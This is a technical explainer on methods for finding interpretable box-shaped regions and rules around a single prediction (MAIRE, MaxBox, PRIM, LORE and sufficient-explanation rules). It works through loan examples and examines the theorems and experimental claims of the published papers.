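The function sgn returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. When the exact precision on the sample is above τ, the square bracket is 0 and only coverage counts. When the precision is below τ, the bracket is 2 and the score rewards precision as well. A box therefore tends to grow until it contains too many inputs with other predictions, and then the precision term makes it shrink.

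The last line penalizes a box for leaving out the instance x. It adds up how far each lower edge l_j has risen above the instance's value and how far each upper edge u_j has fallen below it. In one synthetic test, a strip of the other class separated the instance from a large rectangle of its own class. The final box left the instance out when λ2 was 0, because doing so let the box contain less of the strip, but kept it in when λ2 was 5.

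After every step, the method clips the edges to between 0 and 1. Γ never becomes completely flat, so without clipping the box could keep expanding forever. The method uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts each parameter's step size to its recent gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01, it took about 2,500 iterations on average to converge.

### Two bands beside a rectangle

Gradient ascent may stop at a peak of the score that isn't the highest. Sharma and colleagues show this with a model that has two inputs and predicts one class inside a rectangle and the other everywhere else. For an instance inside the rectangle, the box grows to fill it. For an instance outside, there are two good boxes, a vertical band that runs the full height of the input space and a horizontal band that runs its full width. The method found the vertical band, which was larger, but Sharma and colleagues say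 it could just as well have ended with the horizontal one. To get from one band to the other, the box would have to lose coverage or take in part of the rectangle, and both lower the score.

Other peaks are easier to reach. In the two-input loan model, a search that extends one edge at a time gets stuck at the maximal box [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.8]. Gradient ascent can raise one upper edge while lowering the other. The area rises steadily as the box changes into the square with side 0.5, which is the largest box, so the method could reach it with accurate gradients.

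In a test with a circular class, the final box almost encloses the circle at a threshold of τ = 0.80 and is smaller at τ = 0.95. This is consistent with the geometry, since a circle fills 78.5% of the square drawn tightly around it, just under 0.80.

### Do the theorems cover the experiments?

Sharma and colleagues prove that approximate coverage stays close to exact coverage if c1 is below 1/(2D) and c_h is above 1 − 1/(4D). The proof also requires c_h to be below 1 − c1/2, although this inequality is reversed in the lemma. With 14 features and an exact coverage of 0.25, the approximation would lie between about 0.245 and 0.263.

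All the experiments use c1 = 0.4 and c_h = 0.8, which meet both of the theorem's conditions for one feature but neither for two or more. Sharma and colleagues plotted the approximations against the exact values and found a close match, but this was for a model with one feature, the only case where the theorem applies with these values. For each real dataset, they measured the mean squared error over 100 explanations. The table gives its square root, which is on the same 0-to-1 scale as coverage and precision.

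| Dataset | Features | c1 must be below | Error in coverage | Error in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.063 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Sharma and colleagues call these differences insignificant and say they shrink as the number of features grows, as the theory predicts. Neither claim fits the precision figures. An error of 0.57 is very large when the user wants a precision of 0.95, and Adult has larger errors than Abalone despite having more features. The theory predicts better approximations in high dimensions only because it requires c1 and c_h to move closer to 0 and 1 as features are added.

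With fixed constants, adding features makes it easier for an input outside the box to count as inside. Three features give six comparisons, and an input that fails one can still average 5/6, or 0.83, which is above the cutoff of 0.8. On Adult, an input can fail five of 28 comparisons and still count as inside if it passes the others by a wide margin.

Small errors in coverage can also become large errors in precision. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs are in the box and all 20 share the instance's prediction, as do one fifth of the 980 outside. If h is 0.95 for each input inside and 0.04 for each one outside, the approximate coverage is 0.058 instead of 0.02, an error of less than 0.04. But the outside inputs together have about twice the weight of those inside, so the approximate precision is 0.46 when the exact precision is 1. The approximate precision is likely to be least accurate for boxes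 that explain rare predictions, because most of the weight from outside the box then comes from inputs with the other prediction.

The theorem on precision gives little protection even when its conditions hold. If the approximate precision reaches τ, it guarantees only that

exact precision ≥ τ / [ 1 + (1/coverage) × 4D/(4D − 1) ]

For a coverage of 0.25 and a target of 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.19, so a box could satisfy the bound even if four out of five inputs in it received a different prediction. The steps of the proof support a tighter bound, with 1/(4D − 1) in place of 4D/(4D − 1). With 14 features, this raises the guarantee to 0.89, which would be useful, but the guarantee still requires c1 to be below 0.036.

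Such a small c1 would shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 125 on Adult, because each edge affects h through two applications of Γ and the gradient therefore scales with the square of c1. Adam compensates for gradients that are small overall, but the penalty for excluding the instance would not shrink with them, so λ2 would probably need retuning.

### Checking the exact precision

The method can use exact precision, rather than its own approximation, to choose which box to return. Dandl and colleagues, who adapted the original code to require a precision of 1, describe a search that calculates the exact precision on the sample at every iteration. The search keeps the largest box so far that meets the threshold and returns it at the end, so it would never return a box with an approximate precision of 0.95 but an exact precision of 0.40.

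This check improves how boxes are selected, but it doesn't change how the search finds them. When the exact precision falls below τ, the approximate precision still determines how the edges move. If its gradient points the wrong way, the search may find only a few acceptable boxes, all of them small. The user then receives a correct box that is narrower than it needs to be and can't tell that a wider one exists.

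"Exact" also refers only to the sample. Dandl and colleagues warn that a finite set of points can leave parts of a box unchecked, and the prediction may differ there. For example, a box fixed in advance with a true precision of only 86% would still have about a 5% chance that all 20 sample points inside it keep the prediction. MAIRE picks the largest acceptable box out of some 2,500, all judged on the same points, which makes a lucky result more likely. Unlike Anchors, it compares the sample precision directly with the threshold, without a confidence bound.

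### Sharper ways to combine conditions

Some of the error comes from averaging the comparisons, since a high average can hide a failed comparison. Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, also learn interval edges by gradient, though they look for groups of people with unusual survival times rather than explain single predictions. They combine conditions with a weighted harmonic mean, which falls towards zero when any one condition does. If 13 conditions score 1 and a fourteenth scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.93, while the harmonic mean with equal weights is 0.12.

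They also lower a temperature during training. At a high temperature the edges are gradual, so even distant points affect the gradient. The edges become almost sharp as the temperature falls. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) uses the same technique to predict events, and its smoothed interval test converges to the exact one as the temperature approaches zero. MAIRE's constants never change, so its approximation stays equally rough in every iteration.

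*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) stores each interval as a centre and a positive half-width, so the lower edge cannot pass the upper one. In MAIRE, only the penalty for excluding the instance discourages this.

It is less clear how much gradients help in placing conditions. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, studied classifiers that combine many rules. Random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published gradient-based rule learner they tested. A single box has no weights that could make up for badly placed edges, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it suggests comparing MAIRE with a simple control, a search that moves the edges at random and applies the same exact check.

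### Categories and the removal of features

Intervals make no sense for a feature such as housing, whose values have no order. Sharma and colleagues turn each category into a column that is 1 if the input belongs to it and 0 otherwise. If the box allows both values in a column, they drop the column from the explanation. If it allows only 1, they report that the feature must keep the instance's value. Dandl and colleagues object that each categorical feature must then either stay unchanged or be free to take any value. The box could not, for example, limit the car buyer's job to "skilled or highly skilled". Their version lets the box exclude individual categories.

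The columns also cause a problem for the smooth formulas. A value exactly on a lower edge scores 0.5, and once clipping has set a column's lower edge to 0, every 0 in that column lies on the edge. Such columns therefore lower an input's average even when the box doesn't restrict them.

For ordered values, such as a number of rooms, the method moves each edge inwards to the nearest value that occurs, which changes neither coverage nor precision.

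A finished box may still restrict dozens of features, so the user can set a maximum number, K. The method removes features one at a time, giving each its full range, until at most K remain. Each time, it removes the feature that adds the most coverage while keeping precision above the threshold. If every removal would bring precision below the threshold, it removes the feature that lowers precision least.

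The length limit therefore takes priority over the precision the user asked for. In the loan model, the largest box at 95% precision is the square with side 0.594. If K is 1, removing either feature leaves a rule such as "the requested sum is at most 0.594", which has a precision of only 70%. Tightening the remaining edge to 0.2 would raise the precision to 90%, but the removal step doesn't move that edge. Forced removals may be why two of the three sample rules that Sharma and colleagues print have a precision of 0.94, just under the 0.95 they use in their tabular comparisons.

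The order of removal also ranks the features. For images, each feature records whether one segment of the picture is present. Sharma and colleagues applied MAIRE to VGG16, an image classifier that had correctly recognised a bluetick, a breed of hunting dog. The segments MAIRE selected came mostly from the background, and VGG16 still recognised the breed from those segments alone, with a confidence of 0.953. Removing the snow segment reduced its confidence to 0.007.

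## How can a box be shrunk or grown around an instance?

MAIRE is one of three box-finding methods that Dandl and colleagues fit into a common framework. The other two, MaxBox and PRIM, come from data mining, where analysts use them to find unusual groups in recorded data, such as patients who do especially well on a treatment. Neither was designed to explain predictions, and neither originally had to keep a particular input in the box.

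Dandl and colleagues call their boxes interpretable regional descriptors and produce them in five steps:

1. Restrict the search to the part of the input space that a homogeneous box could reach.
2. Choose a sample of inputs from that part and query the black box on each of them.
3. Start either with the largest box allowed or with the instance alone.
4. Move the edges.
5. Optionally, correct the edges with fresh queries.

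The fourth step uses only the answers from the second, so a long search needs no more queries than a short one.

### A limit from changing one feature at a time

Starting at the instance, the method first moves each numeric feature up or down in small, equal steps, holding the other features fixed, until the prediction changes. For each categorical feature, it tries every category and keeps those that leave the prediction unchanged. The resulting ranges form a box, called the outer box.

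Every homogeneous box that contains the instance lies inside the outer box. Suppose that lowering feature j alone from the instance's value first changes the prediction at l. If a box contains the instance and extends below l, its interval for feature j includes l, because an interval has no gaps. The box also includes the instance's values for all the other features, so it contains the input that differs from the instance only in having the value l for feature j. The model gives that input a different prediction, so the box isn't homogeneous. The same argument works for upper edges and for categories.

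In the proof, a box is homogeneous only if every input in it has the same prediction as the instance, which is slightly stricter than requiring a precision of 1. The proof also holds when the search takes coarse steps. Such a search may skip the first change in prediction and set the limit too far out, but this only makes the outer box larger than necessary.

For the loan applicant at (0.2, 0.3), the outer box runs from 0 to 0.7 for the requested sum and from 0 to 0.8 for the debt. The outer box for the 22-year-old car buyer takes up about 13% of the input space by volume, so the first step removes most of the space with little work. The harder step is finding her final box, which takes up less than a thousandth of the outer box.

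The limit applies only to homogeneous boxes. For the applicant at (0.49, 0.50), the outer box ends at 0.5 for the sum and 0.51 for the debt. The square with side 0.594 contains her, has a precision of 95%, and extends well beyond both limits. A search that tolerates some impurity would therefore miss good boxes if it started from the outer box.

### Choosing the sample

If the sample is the training data, the search can use only the rows inside the outer box. In a dataset with many features, few rows may remain. Even fewer remain if the user declares some features unchangeable, because each usable row must then match the instance exactly on those features.

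Dandl and colleagues suggest drawing new inputs uniformly from the outer box instead, all of which are usable. In their experiments, a new sample twice the size of the training data gave the search about ten times as many usable points. Some of these points may describe people who are very unlikely to exist. Dandl and colleagues accept this because they want the box to describe the model, not the process that generated the data.

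The following eight points are enough to follow both data-mining methods by hand. All eight lie inside the outer box of the applicant at (0.2, 0.3). The loan model approves a point if its two values sum to at most 1.

| Point | Requested sum | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.75 | approved |
| B | 0.55 | 0.35 | approved |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | approved |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | approved |
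| E | 0.15 | 0.20 | approved |
| F | 0.05 | 0.40 | approved |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.60 | refused |
| R | 0.65 | 0.70 | refused |

### MaxBox: excluding one point at a time

In *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis*, Eckstein, Hammer and colleagues (2002) take a set of positive points and a set of negative points and look for the box that contains as many positive points as possible and no negative ones. Their branch and bound algorithm, which Dandl and colleagues call MaxBox, splits the problem into smaller ones and discards any that cannot lead to a better answer than the best one found so far.

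MaxBox begins with a box around all the data. If the box contains negative points, the algorithm picks one and creates several smaller boxes, each with one edge moved past that point to exclude it. This step can't rule out a good answer, because any box without the negative point must lie entirely to one side of it in at least one feature, and so fits inside at least one of the smaller boxes.

The algorithm then repeats the step on the smaller boxes. Shrinking a box can never add positive points, so no box inside it can contain more of them than it does. If a box has no more positive points than the best homogeneous box found so far, the algorithm discards it and every box inside it.

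In the version by Dandl and colleagues, the search first works on whichever box it has cut most often, so that it quickly finds a homogeneous box. It cannot discard anything until it has one. After that, it gives priority to boxes with a high ratio of positive to negative points.

In the loan example, the approved points are positive and the refused points negative. Suppose the search begins by excluding R.

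| Box | Approved points | Refused points | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer box | 6 | Q, R | exclude R |
| Sum below 0.65 | 6 | Q | exclude Q |
| Debt below 0.70 | 5 | Q | wait |
| Sum below 0.45 | 4 | none | keep as the best so far |
| Sum below 0.65, debt below 0.60 | 5 | none | keep as the new best |

The box with debt below 0.70 has yet to be examined. It contains five approved points, so no box inside it can contain more than the best box found so far, which also has five. The search discards it and ends. The best box is the answer, and it contains every approved point except A.

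If the search had begun with Q, it would have finished after one split. To exclude Q, the box must keep either the sum below 0.45, which leaves four approved points, or the debt below 0.60, which leaves five. Both boxes also exclude R. MaxBox uses such counts to decide which point to exclude next.

The same counts give a tighter bound than the total number of approved points. Louveaux and Mathieu (2014), in *A combinatorial branch-and-bound algorithm for box search*, derive such a bound for a related problem. For each way of excluding a given point, they count the positive points that could remain, then take the highest count. For Q, the highest count is five, so the bound shows before any splitting that no homogeneous box can contain all six approved points.

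### What MaxBox needed to explain a prediction

Two changes turned MaxBox into a method for explaining predictions. The original algorithm needs data with two classes, so Dandl and colleagues label a point positive if the black box's output for it counts as unchanged, and negative otherwise. This works for any model, including one with numeric outputs, because every output falls either inside or outside the closeness interval.

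They also discard every box that doesn't contain the instance, which makes the search faster as well as local. Louveaux and Mathieu point out that the original algorithm may create two new boxes per feature at each split, one on either side of the excluded point, which can be too many when there are many features. The instance lies on only one side of that point, so at most one new box per feature survives. With nine numeric features, each split leaves at most nine new boxes instead of 18. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.3), the boxes on the far side of Q require a sum above 0.45 or a debt above 0.60, so neither contains her and both are discarded.

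If MaxBox runs to the end, it is guaranteed to return a homogeneous box with as many positive sample points as possible. This may take very long, since Eckstein and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when the number of features isn't fixed. The guarantee also applies only to the sample. The box in the example extends to a sum of 0.65 and a debt of 0.60, and the loan model refuses everyone near that corner, so the box's true precision is 92%.

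MaxBox cannot accept a little impurity in exchange for a larger box. The problem that Louveaux and Mathieu study allows this by giving each point a positive or negative value and looking for the box with the highest total. If an approved point has a value of 1 and a refused point −19, any box with a total above zero has a precision above 95% on the sample. But the box with the highest total may not be the largest one above that threshold, because each refused point still reduces the total. Their problem also doesn't require the box to contain a particular instance, so an explanation method would have to add that condition.

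### PRIM: peeling and pasting

PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, also starts with a large box and shrinks it, but it never goes back to try a different path. Friedman and Fisher (1999) developed it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* to find regions where some outcome is much higher than average.

Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) describe the original PRIM procedure in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*. At each step, PRIM compares thin slices at both ends of every numeric feature, each containing a small share α of the points still in the box, usually 5% to 10%. It removes the slice that leaves the highest average outcome in the box, and repeats this until the box's share of all the data falls to a minimum set by the user.

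PRIM is patient because it removes so little data at a time. With α at 5%, it takes 45 steps to cut the box down to a tenth of the data. A decision tree that halves the data at each split reaches that size in three or four splits, so it has far fewer chances to make up for a bad one. Ott and Hapfelmeier warn against making α too small, though, because random variation in the data then strongly influences the box.

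Even patient peeling doesn't look ahead, so an early cut may become unnecessary once later cuts have removed the same bad points from another direction. PRIM therefore ends with a pasting phase that extends the box again, one slice at a time, as long as the average outcome doesn't fall.

In the original method, the user can plot the average outcome against box size at every step and pick a compromise. Dandl and colleagues instead require a precision of 1. They count an unchanged prediction as 1 and a changed one as 0, so the average outcome is the precision on the sample. Peeling stops as soon as the box is homogeneous, and pasting adds the largest slice that keeps it homogeneous until no such slice is left. To keep the instance in the box, they shorten any slice that would reach past it, and they never remove the instance's own category. When several slices are equally good, PRIM picks one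 at random.

### Three runs on the same eight points

Suppose each slice contains one point. R has the highest requested sum and the model refuses it, so PRIM removes it first, which raises the precision from 6/8 to 6/7. Q is the only refused point left, but it isn't at the edge of the box in either feature. Every available slice now contains an approved point, so they all tie and PRIM picks one at random.

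In a lucky run, PRIM removes A from the top of the debt range. Q then has the highest debt in the box, and the next slice removes it. The box then contains B, C, D, E and F, the same five points as MaxBox's box.

In another run, PRIM first removes C, which has the highest remaining sum, then A, then Q, leaving four approved points. Removing C was unnecessary because the lower limit on debt is enough to exclude Q. Pasting extends the range of the sum to include C again, so the run ends with the same five points.

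The third run ends with four points in the box when five were possible. PRIM removes C and then B, both from the top of the range for the sum. Q now has the highest sum in the box, so PRIM removes it too, leaving A, D, E and F. PRIM can't recover B by pasting, because the box would have to extend past Q and pasting must keep the box homogeneous.

Louveaux and Mathieu object that PRIM doesn't guarantee the quality of its answer. In the third run, for example, a better box exists, but it can't be detected by looking at the final one. In exchange, PRIM's running time is predictable, because each peeling step compares only a few slices.

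### Growing from the instance

The adapted MAIRE instead starts with a box that contains only the instance and uses gradients to move all the edges outwards. The original MAIRE ran for a set number of iterations. Dandl and colleagues let the box grow until its precision on the sample first falls below 1, then allow another 100 iterations.

A search that starts small has a valid box from the beginning, though a tiny one. MaxBox and PRIM, by contrast, may have no homogeneous box to return if the user interrupts them early. The drawback of starting small is that the result depends on which refused point the growing box meets first. Suppose the box grows equally fast in every direction from (0.2, 0.3). It reaches Q when the upper limits are 0.5 for the sum and 0.6 for the debt, and it then contains only D, E and F.

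The final box depends on which limit is lowered. If the limit on debt falls, the limit on the sum can keep rising until the box also contains B and C. If the limit on the sum falls, the box can extend upwards to include A, but never B or C. MaxBox compares the two options by counting points. MAIRE follows a smoothed approximation of the counts near the current edges, and this approximation may favour the wrong option.

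### Correcting the edges with fresh queries

All three methods place the box's edges using a finite sample, so the box may contain refused inputs that fall between the sample points. It may also be too small, because the last approved point in the sample can lie well short of the true boundary. Dandl and colleagues therefore add a step that peels and pastes like PRIM but makes new queries to the black box during the process. Each slice covers a fixed share of the feature's full range, 10% in their experiments, rather than a fixed share of the points.

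The step first draws new inputs from the whole box. If any of them gets a different prediction, it queries 100 new inputs in each slice at the edges and removes the slice with the lowest precision in proportion to its size. It repeats this until no slice contains an input with a changed prediction. It then tries to add slices back, each time choosing the largest one in which all new inputs keep the prediction. If no slice of the full width qualifies, it tries slices half as wide, down to 5% of the feature's range.

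MaxBox's answer in the loan example has a precision of 92%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table below ranks slices by their exact precision alone. The lower edges are at 0 throughout, and the slices at those edges contain no refused inputs.

| Upper limits (sum, debt) | Top slice of the sum | Top slice of the debt | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.60 | 66.7% | 69.2% | sum |
| 0.55, 0.60 | 83.3% | 81.8% | debt |
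| 0.55, 0.50 | 97.5% | 97.7% | sum |
| 0.45, 0.50 | 100% | 100% | none |

Adding a full slice of width 0.1 to either side would bring back some refused inputs. A half slice of width 0.05 fits on both sides, and the one that extends the sum is slightly larger. Adding it produces the square with side 0.5, the largest homogeneous box in the model.

The failed PRIM run's box, which allows a sum of up to 0.45 and a debt of up to 0.80, also becomes the square after three cuts to the debt followed by the same half slice. This fits Dandl and colleagues' benchmark results, in which the methods' boxes became more similar in quality after this step.

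In the third row of the table, however, the two slices differ by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to detect reliably with 100 queries per slice. If the step had cut the debt instead, the box would have ended with limits of 0.55 and 0.45. That box is also maximal and has nearly the same area (0.2475 instead of 0.25). Two runs on the same instance can therefore give different explanations, and Dandl and colleagues found that the extra sampling made the boxes less stable.

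The correction also takes many queries. In the example, MaxBox needed eight queries after the first step had found the outer box, but correcting its answer would take more than 2,000. In the experiments by Dandl and colleagues, the correction took about 57,000 more queries on average. This is no problem for a small model on the user's own computer, but it could be very expensive if the user has to pay a service for each query.

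The peeling rule can also leave a pocket of refused inputs in the middle of the box, because it only tests slices at the edges and stops when all of them look clean, with a precision of 1. This can happen even when the first check has found the refused inputs. The adapted PRIM avoids this problem by peeling until the whole box is homogeneous on its sample, even if that means removing clean slices.

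### What a feature's range reveals

The two theorems by Dandl and colleagues about individual features have short proofs. A maximal box must cover the full range of any feature the model never uses, because extending the box along that feature would change no predictions.

A feature is locally relevant if changing it alone can change the instance's prediction. A homogeneous box around the instance cannot include such a feature's full range, because the box also contains the instance's values for the other features and would then include an input with a different prediction.

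Most readers will want to use the theorems in reverse, to learn about the model from the box. If a maximal box restricts a feature, the model uses that feature somewhere. If a homogeneous box gives a feature its full range, changing that feature alone cannot change the prediction for any input in the box, including the instance being explained.

If the steps were fine enough, a feature is locally relevant exactly when the outer box restricts it. The final box adds information about combinations of features, which is why it limits the car buyer's age even though the outer box doesn't.

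Neither theorem implies that a feature with its full range is unimportant to the model as a whole, or even to every explanation of the same instance. For example, a model from Lemhadri and colleagues outputs x1 times x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. If the instance is (0, 0) and outputs between −0.25 and 0.25 count as unchanged, one maximal box gives x1 its full range and restricts x2 to between −0.25 and 0.25. Another gives x2 its full range and restricts x1 to between −0.25 and 0.25. A user who sees only one of these boxes could easily conclude that the model hardly depends on the unrestricted input, and the search determines which input that is.

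The theorems also assume that the box is maximal and homogeneous, but a search can check this only on its sample. Suppose every loan application also has a reference number between 0 and 1, which the model ignores, and Q happens to have the highest number in the sample, 0.9. MaxBox can now exclude R by keeping the sum below 0.65, and Q by keeping the reference number below 0.9. Neither cut removes an approved point, so MaxBox chooses this box, which contains all six, over the earlier one, which contains five. But the new box restricts a feature the model never uses, and its true precision is only 80.5%.

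Fresh queries would expose the error, because the model refuses anyone with Q's sum and debt regardless of the reference number. Once peeling has lowered the limits on the sum and the debt far enough, pasting can restore the reference number's full range. A user who wants to draw conclusions about features should therefore run the correction step first, particularly if the sample is small and there are many features. The conclusions also don't extend to features the user declared unchangeable, because the box holds each of them at the instance's value whether or not the model uses it.

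## Can a surrogate model supply the region?

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes. Each branching point tests one feature, for example whether age is at most 25, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a single prediction. The conditions along a path form a rule. One way to find a region is therefore to fit a tree that imitates the black box and read off the path that the instance follows. The tree is then a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the black box. Fitting the tree also sets the region's edges, so they don't need a separate search. But the black box's predictions may differ from the tree's inside the region.

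### Breeding a neighbourhood

LORE, a method that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2019) describe in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, fits its tree to artificial inputs near the instance. Random inputs might include few with a different prediction, which would leave the tree little to separate. LORE instead uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. It runs the search twice. The first run looks for inputs that keep the prediction, and scores each input z by

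score(z) = [1 if f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − distance(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

In the second run, an input earns the first point if its prediction differs from the instance's. Distance ranges from 0 to 1, so an input with the wanted prediction always scores at least as high as an input without it. The last term penalises exact copies of the instance.

Each run starts with copies of the instance. In each of ten generations, LORE selects the highest-scoring inputs, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and replaces other values with random draws from the feature's distribution in the data. LORE then combines equal numbers of inputs from the two runs, labels them with the black box's predictions, and fits the tree to the labeled inputs.

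### One tree, two kinds of rule

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk who earns 800, has no car and is refused a loan. The applicant's path through the local tree gives the factual rule: age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900. Four other paths lead to approval, and LORE counts how many of each path's conditions the applicant fails.

| Path to approval | Conditions failed |
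|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age 18 to 25, employer | 1 |
| Age above 25, income at most 1,500, has a car | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE selects the paths with the fewest failed conditions, here the first two, and returns them as counterfactual rules. It doesn't measure the size of each change, so becoming an employer ranks equally with earning slightly over 100 more.

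An earlier preprint, *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), compared fitting a separate tree for each instance with fitting one tree to all the instances that needed explaining. On COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, the local trees matched the black box with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.992, against 0.935 for the single tree. On German credit data, the scores were 0.988 and 0.571. The local trees had under five levels on average, compared with twelve and six for the single trees, so their rules were shorter.

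### The leaf belongs to the tree

Every input in a leaf gets the same prediction from the tree, but not necessarily from the black box. In the two-input loan model, suppose the genetic search for the applicant at (0.2, 0.3) returns two groups of inputs. The approved inputs are close to her, and their requested amounts are all at most 0.35. The refused inputs are just past the boundary near (0.45, 0.55), and their requested amounts are all at least 0.40. A single cut at a requested amount of 0.375 separates the two groups, so the tree needs no condition on debt.

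The factual rule is then "the requested sum is at most 0.375", which has a precision of only 81%. Someone who asks for 0.3 with a debt of 0.9 meets the rule, but the model refuses her. The counterfactual rule is also wrong, because it implies that the model would refuse the applicant if she asked for slightly more than 0.375, although it would approve her for anything up to 0.7.

Such errors appear in the 2019 article's experiments. Guidotti and colleagues trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on 70% of each of three datasets and explained the models' predictions for the rest. The tree agreed with the black box about the instance being explained in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the model. Agreement was lowest for the random forest on the Adult data, where about one rule in ten explained a decision that the black box hadn't made. The researchers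 also turned the counterfactual rules into concrete inputs and ran the black box on them. It gave the predicted outcome for 87% of these inputs on COMPAS and 78% on German credit.

The usual reply is to measure the surrogate's fidelity, the share of neighbourhood inputs on which it agrees with the black box. High fidelity limits the errors in a leaf, but the limit depends on how much of the neighbourhood the leaf covers:

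precision ≥ 1 − (1 − fidelity) / coverage

All three quantities refer to the neighbourhood. With a fidelity of 99%, a leaf that covers half the neighbourhood has a precision of at least 98%, but a leaf that covers 5% could have a precision as low as 80%. Guidotti and colleagues therefore also measured agreement inside the instance's leaf. The F1 scores within the leaf were 0.937 on COMPAS and 0.920 on German credit, lower than for the whole neighbourhood.

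They computed fidelity on the same inputs that had trained the tree, which favours the tree. In the loan example, both scores would be perfect, because the neighbourhood has no inputs in the part of the leaf where the tree is wrong. Querying the black-box model on new inputs from the whole leaf would reveal the error, as in the correction step that Dandl and colleagues use for their boxes.

### Five neighbourhoods instead of one

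The genetic search is random, so a second run can produce a different tree and a different rule. *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) generates five neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each, and merges the five trees into one. The merged tree gives each input the class that the five trees jointly assign. Pruning then removes branching points whose leaves all have the same class. If the merged tree disagrees with the black box about the instance, the method starts again, which happened in only 0.4% of cases.

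The new version also queries the black box on each counterfactual input and discards any that don't produce the expected outcome. Users can declare some features fixed. In one version of the loan example, being female would have been enough for approval, but an applicant who declares sex fixed won't receive that suggestion.

The 2022 experiments covered four kinds of black box, ten tabular datasets, and one dataset each of images, texts and medical records with several labels. One variant in the experiments fits a single new tree to all five neighbourhoods, after each neighbourhood's own tree has labelled its inputs. In the table, instability measures how much the set of features in the rule changes, either between similar instances or between repeated runs on one instance, so lower values are better.

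| Method | Coverage | Precision | Conditions | Instability, similar instances | Instability, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.284 | 0.912 | 4.95 | 0.174 | 0.651 |
| LORE | 0.492 | 0.993 | 4.92 | 0.123 | 0.259 |
| Merged trees | 0.742 | 0.772 | 3.99 | 0.073 | 0.107 |
| One new tree | 0.485 | 0.998 | 5.11 | 0.083 | 0.107 |

Guidotti and colleagues write that all their versions beat Anchors on coverage and precision, but the merged trees have lower precision. The variant with one new tree looks better for a user who wants a region of unchanged prediction, because it is about as stable as the merged trees and almost every input in its regions keeps the prediction.

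The figure of 0.772 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The merged trees had a fidelity of 0.992, so by the inequality above, a typical leaf with a coverage of 0.742 should have a precision of about 0.99. In the appendix, the merged version has a precision of 0.96 to 1.00 on Adult, COMPAS and German credit. Perhaps the main table measured precision on different inputs.

A change to the scoring may have weakened the neighbourhoods. The second run replaces the full point for a changed prediction with the cosine distance between the input's predicted probabilities and the instance's. If the probability of approval falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the prediction changes but the reward is only 0.08, so an input that keeps the prediction and is slightly closer to the instance can score better. On German credit, the rules covered 87% of their neighbourhoods with a precision of 1.00. At least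 87% of the inputs in those neighbourhoods must therefore have kept the prediction, although the design calls for half.

Averaging over five neighbourhoods reduces random variation, but it can't correct an error that all five share. If each neighbourhood in the loan example had the same gap between approved and refused inputs, all five trees would cut in about the same place. The rule would be stable, but its precision would still be about 81%.

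### Fixing some features and letting the rest vary

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules for explaining any classifier or regressor*, use a random forest as the surrogate, and use it to estimate probabilities. They first ask which features are enough to keep the prediction. For a set S of features, the same-decision probability is

SDP(S) = P( Y = y, given that X_S = x_S )

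Here y is the instance's prediction, and Y is the prediction for an input that shares the instance's values on S and whose other features vary as they do in the data. For a numeric output, the condition Y = y becomes (Y − y)² ≤ t, which gives a closeness interval of √t on each side of y. Amoukou and Brunel suggest setting the interval separately for each instance, using estimated quantiles of the output.

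In the loan model, with every input equally likely, the applicant at (0.2, 0.3) has these probabilities:

| Features held fixed | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| debt | 0.7 |
| requested sum | 0.8 |
| both | 1 |

A set is sufficient if its probability reaches a threshold π and no smaller subset's does. The requested sum is sufficient by itself with π = 0.75, but both features are needed with the recommended π = 0.9.

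A minimal sufficient rule extends this from the instance's exact values to ranges. It uses the smallest possible feature set S and is the largest box on those features in which *every* combination of values has a same-decision probability of at least π. This is stricter than the precision threshold in Anchors, which applies to the average. With π = 0.75, the rule is "the requested sum is at most 0.25", because at 0.25 exactly three quarters of possible debts lead to approval. An average of 75% would allow sums up to 0.5, where only half of possible debts lead to approval.

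When S contains every feature the model uses, the probability for each combination is either 0 or 1, so the rule must be a homogeneous box whatever π is. At π = 0.9, the loan applicant's rule is again the square with side 0.5.

### From a forest to a rule

Computing these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so Amoukou and Brunel estimate them from a table of inputs and their predictions, without querying the model again. They fit a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random resamples of the table. For a new input, each tree gives equal weight to the observations in the same leaf as that input, and the forest averages these weights. To estimate the probability when all the features are fixed, they add up the weights of the observations whose output lies in the closeness interval.

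The method fixes only the features in S and ignores every split on another feature by sending the input down both branches. The input then lands in several leaves, and the method counts only the observations that belong to all of them. It considers only the ten features that the forest splits on most often, which limits the number of possible sets to 1,024.

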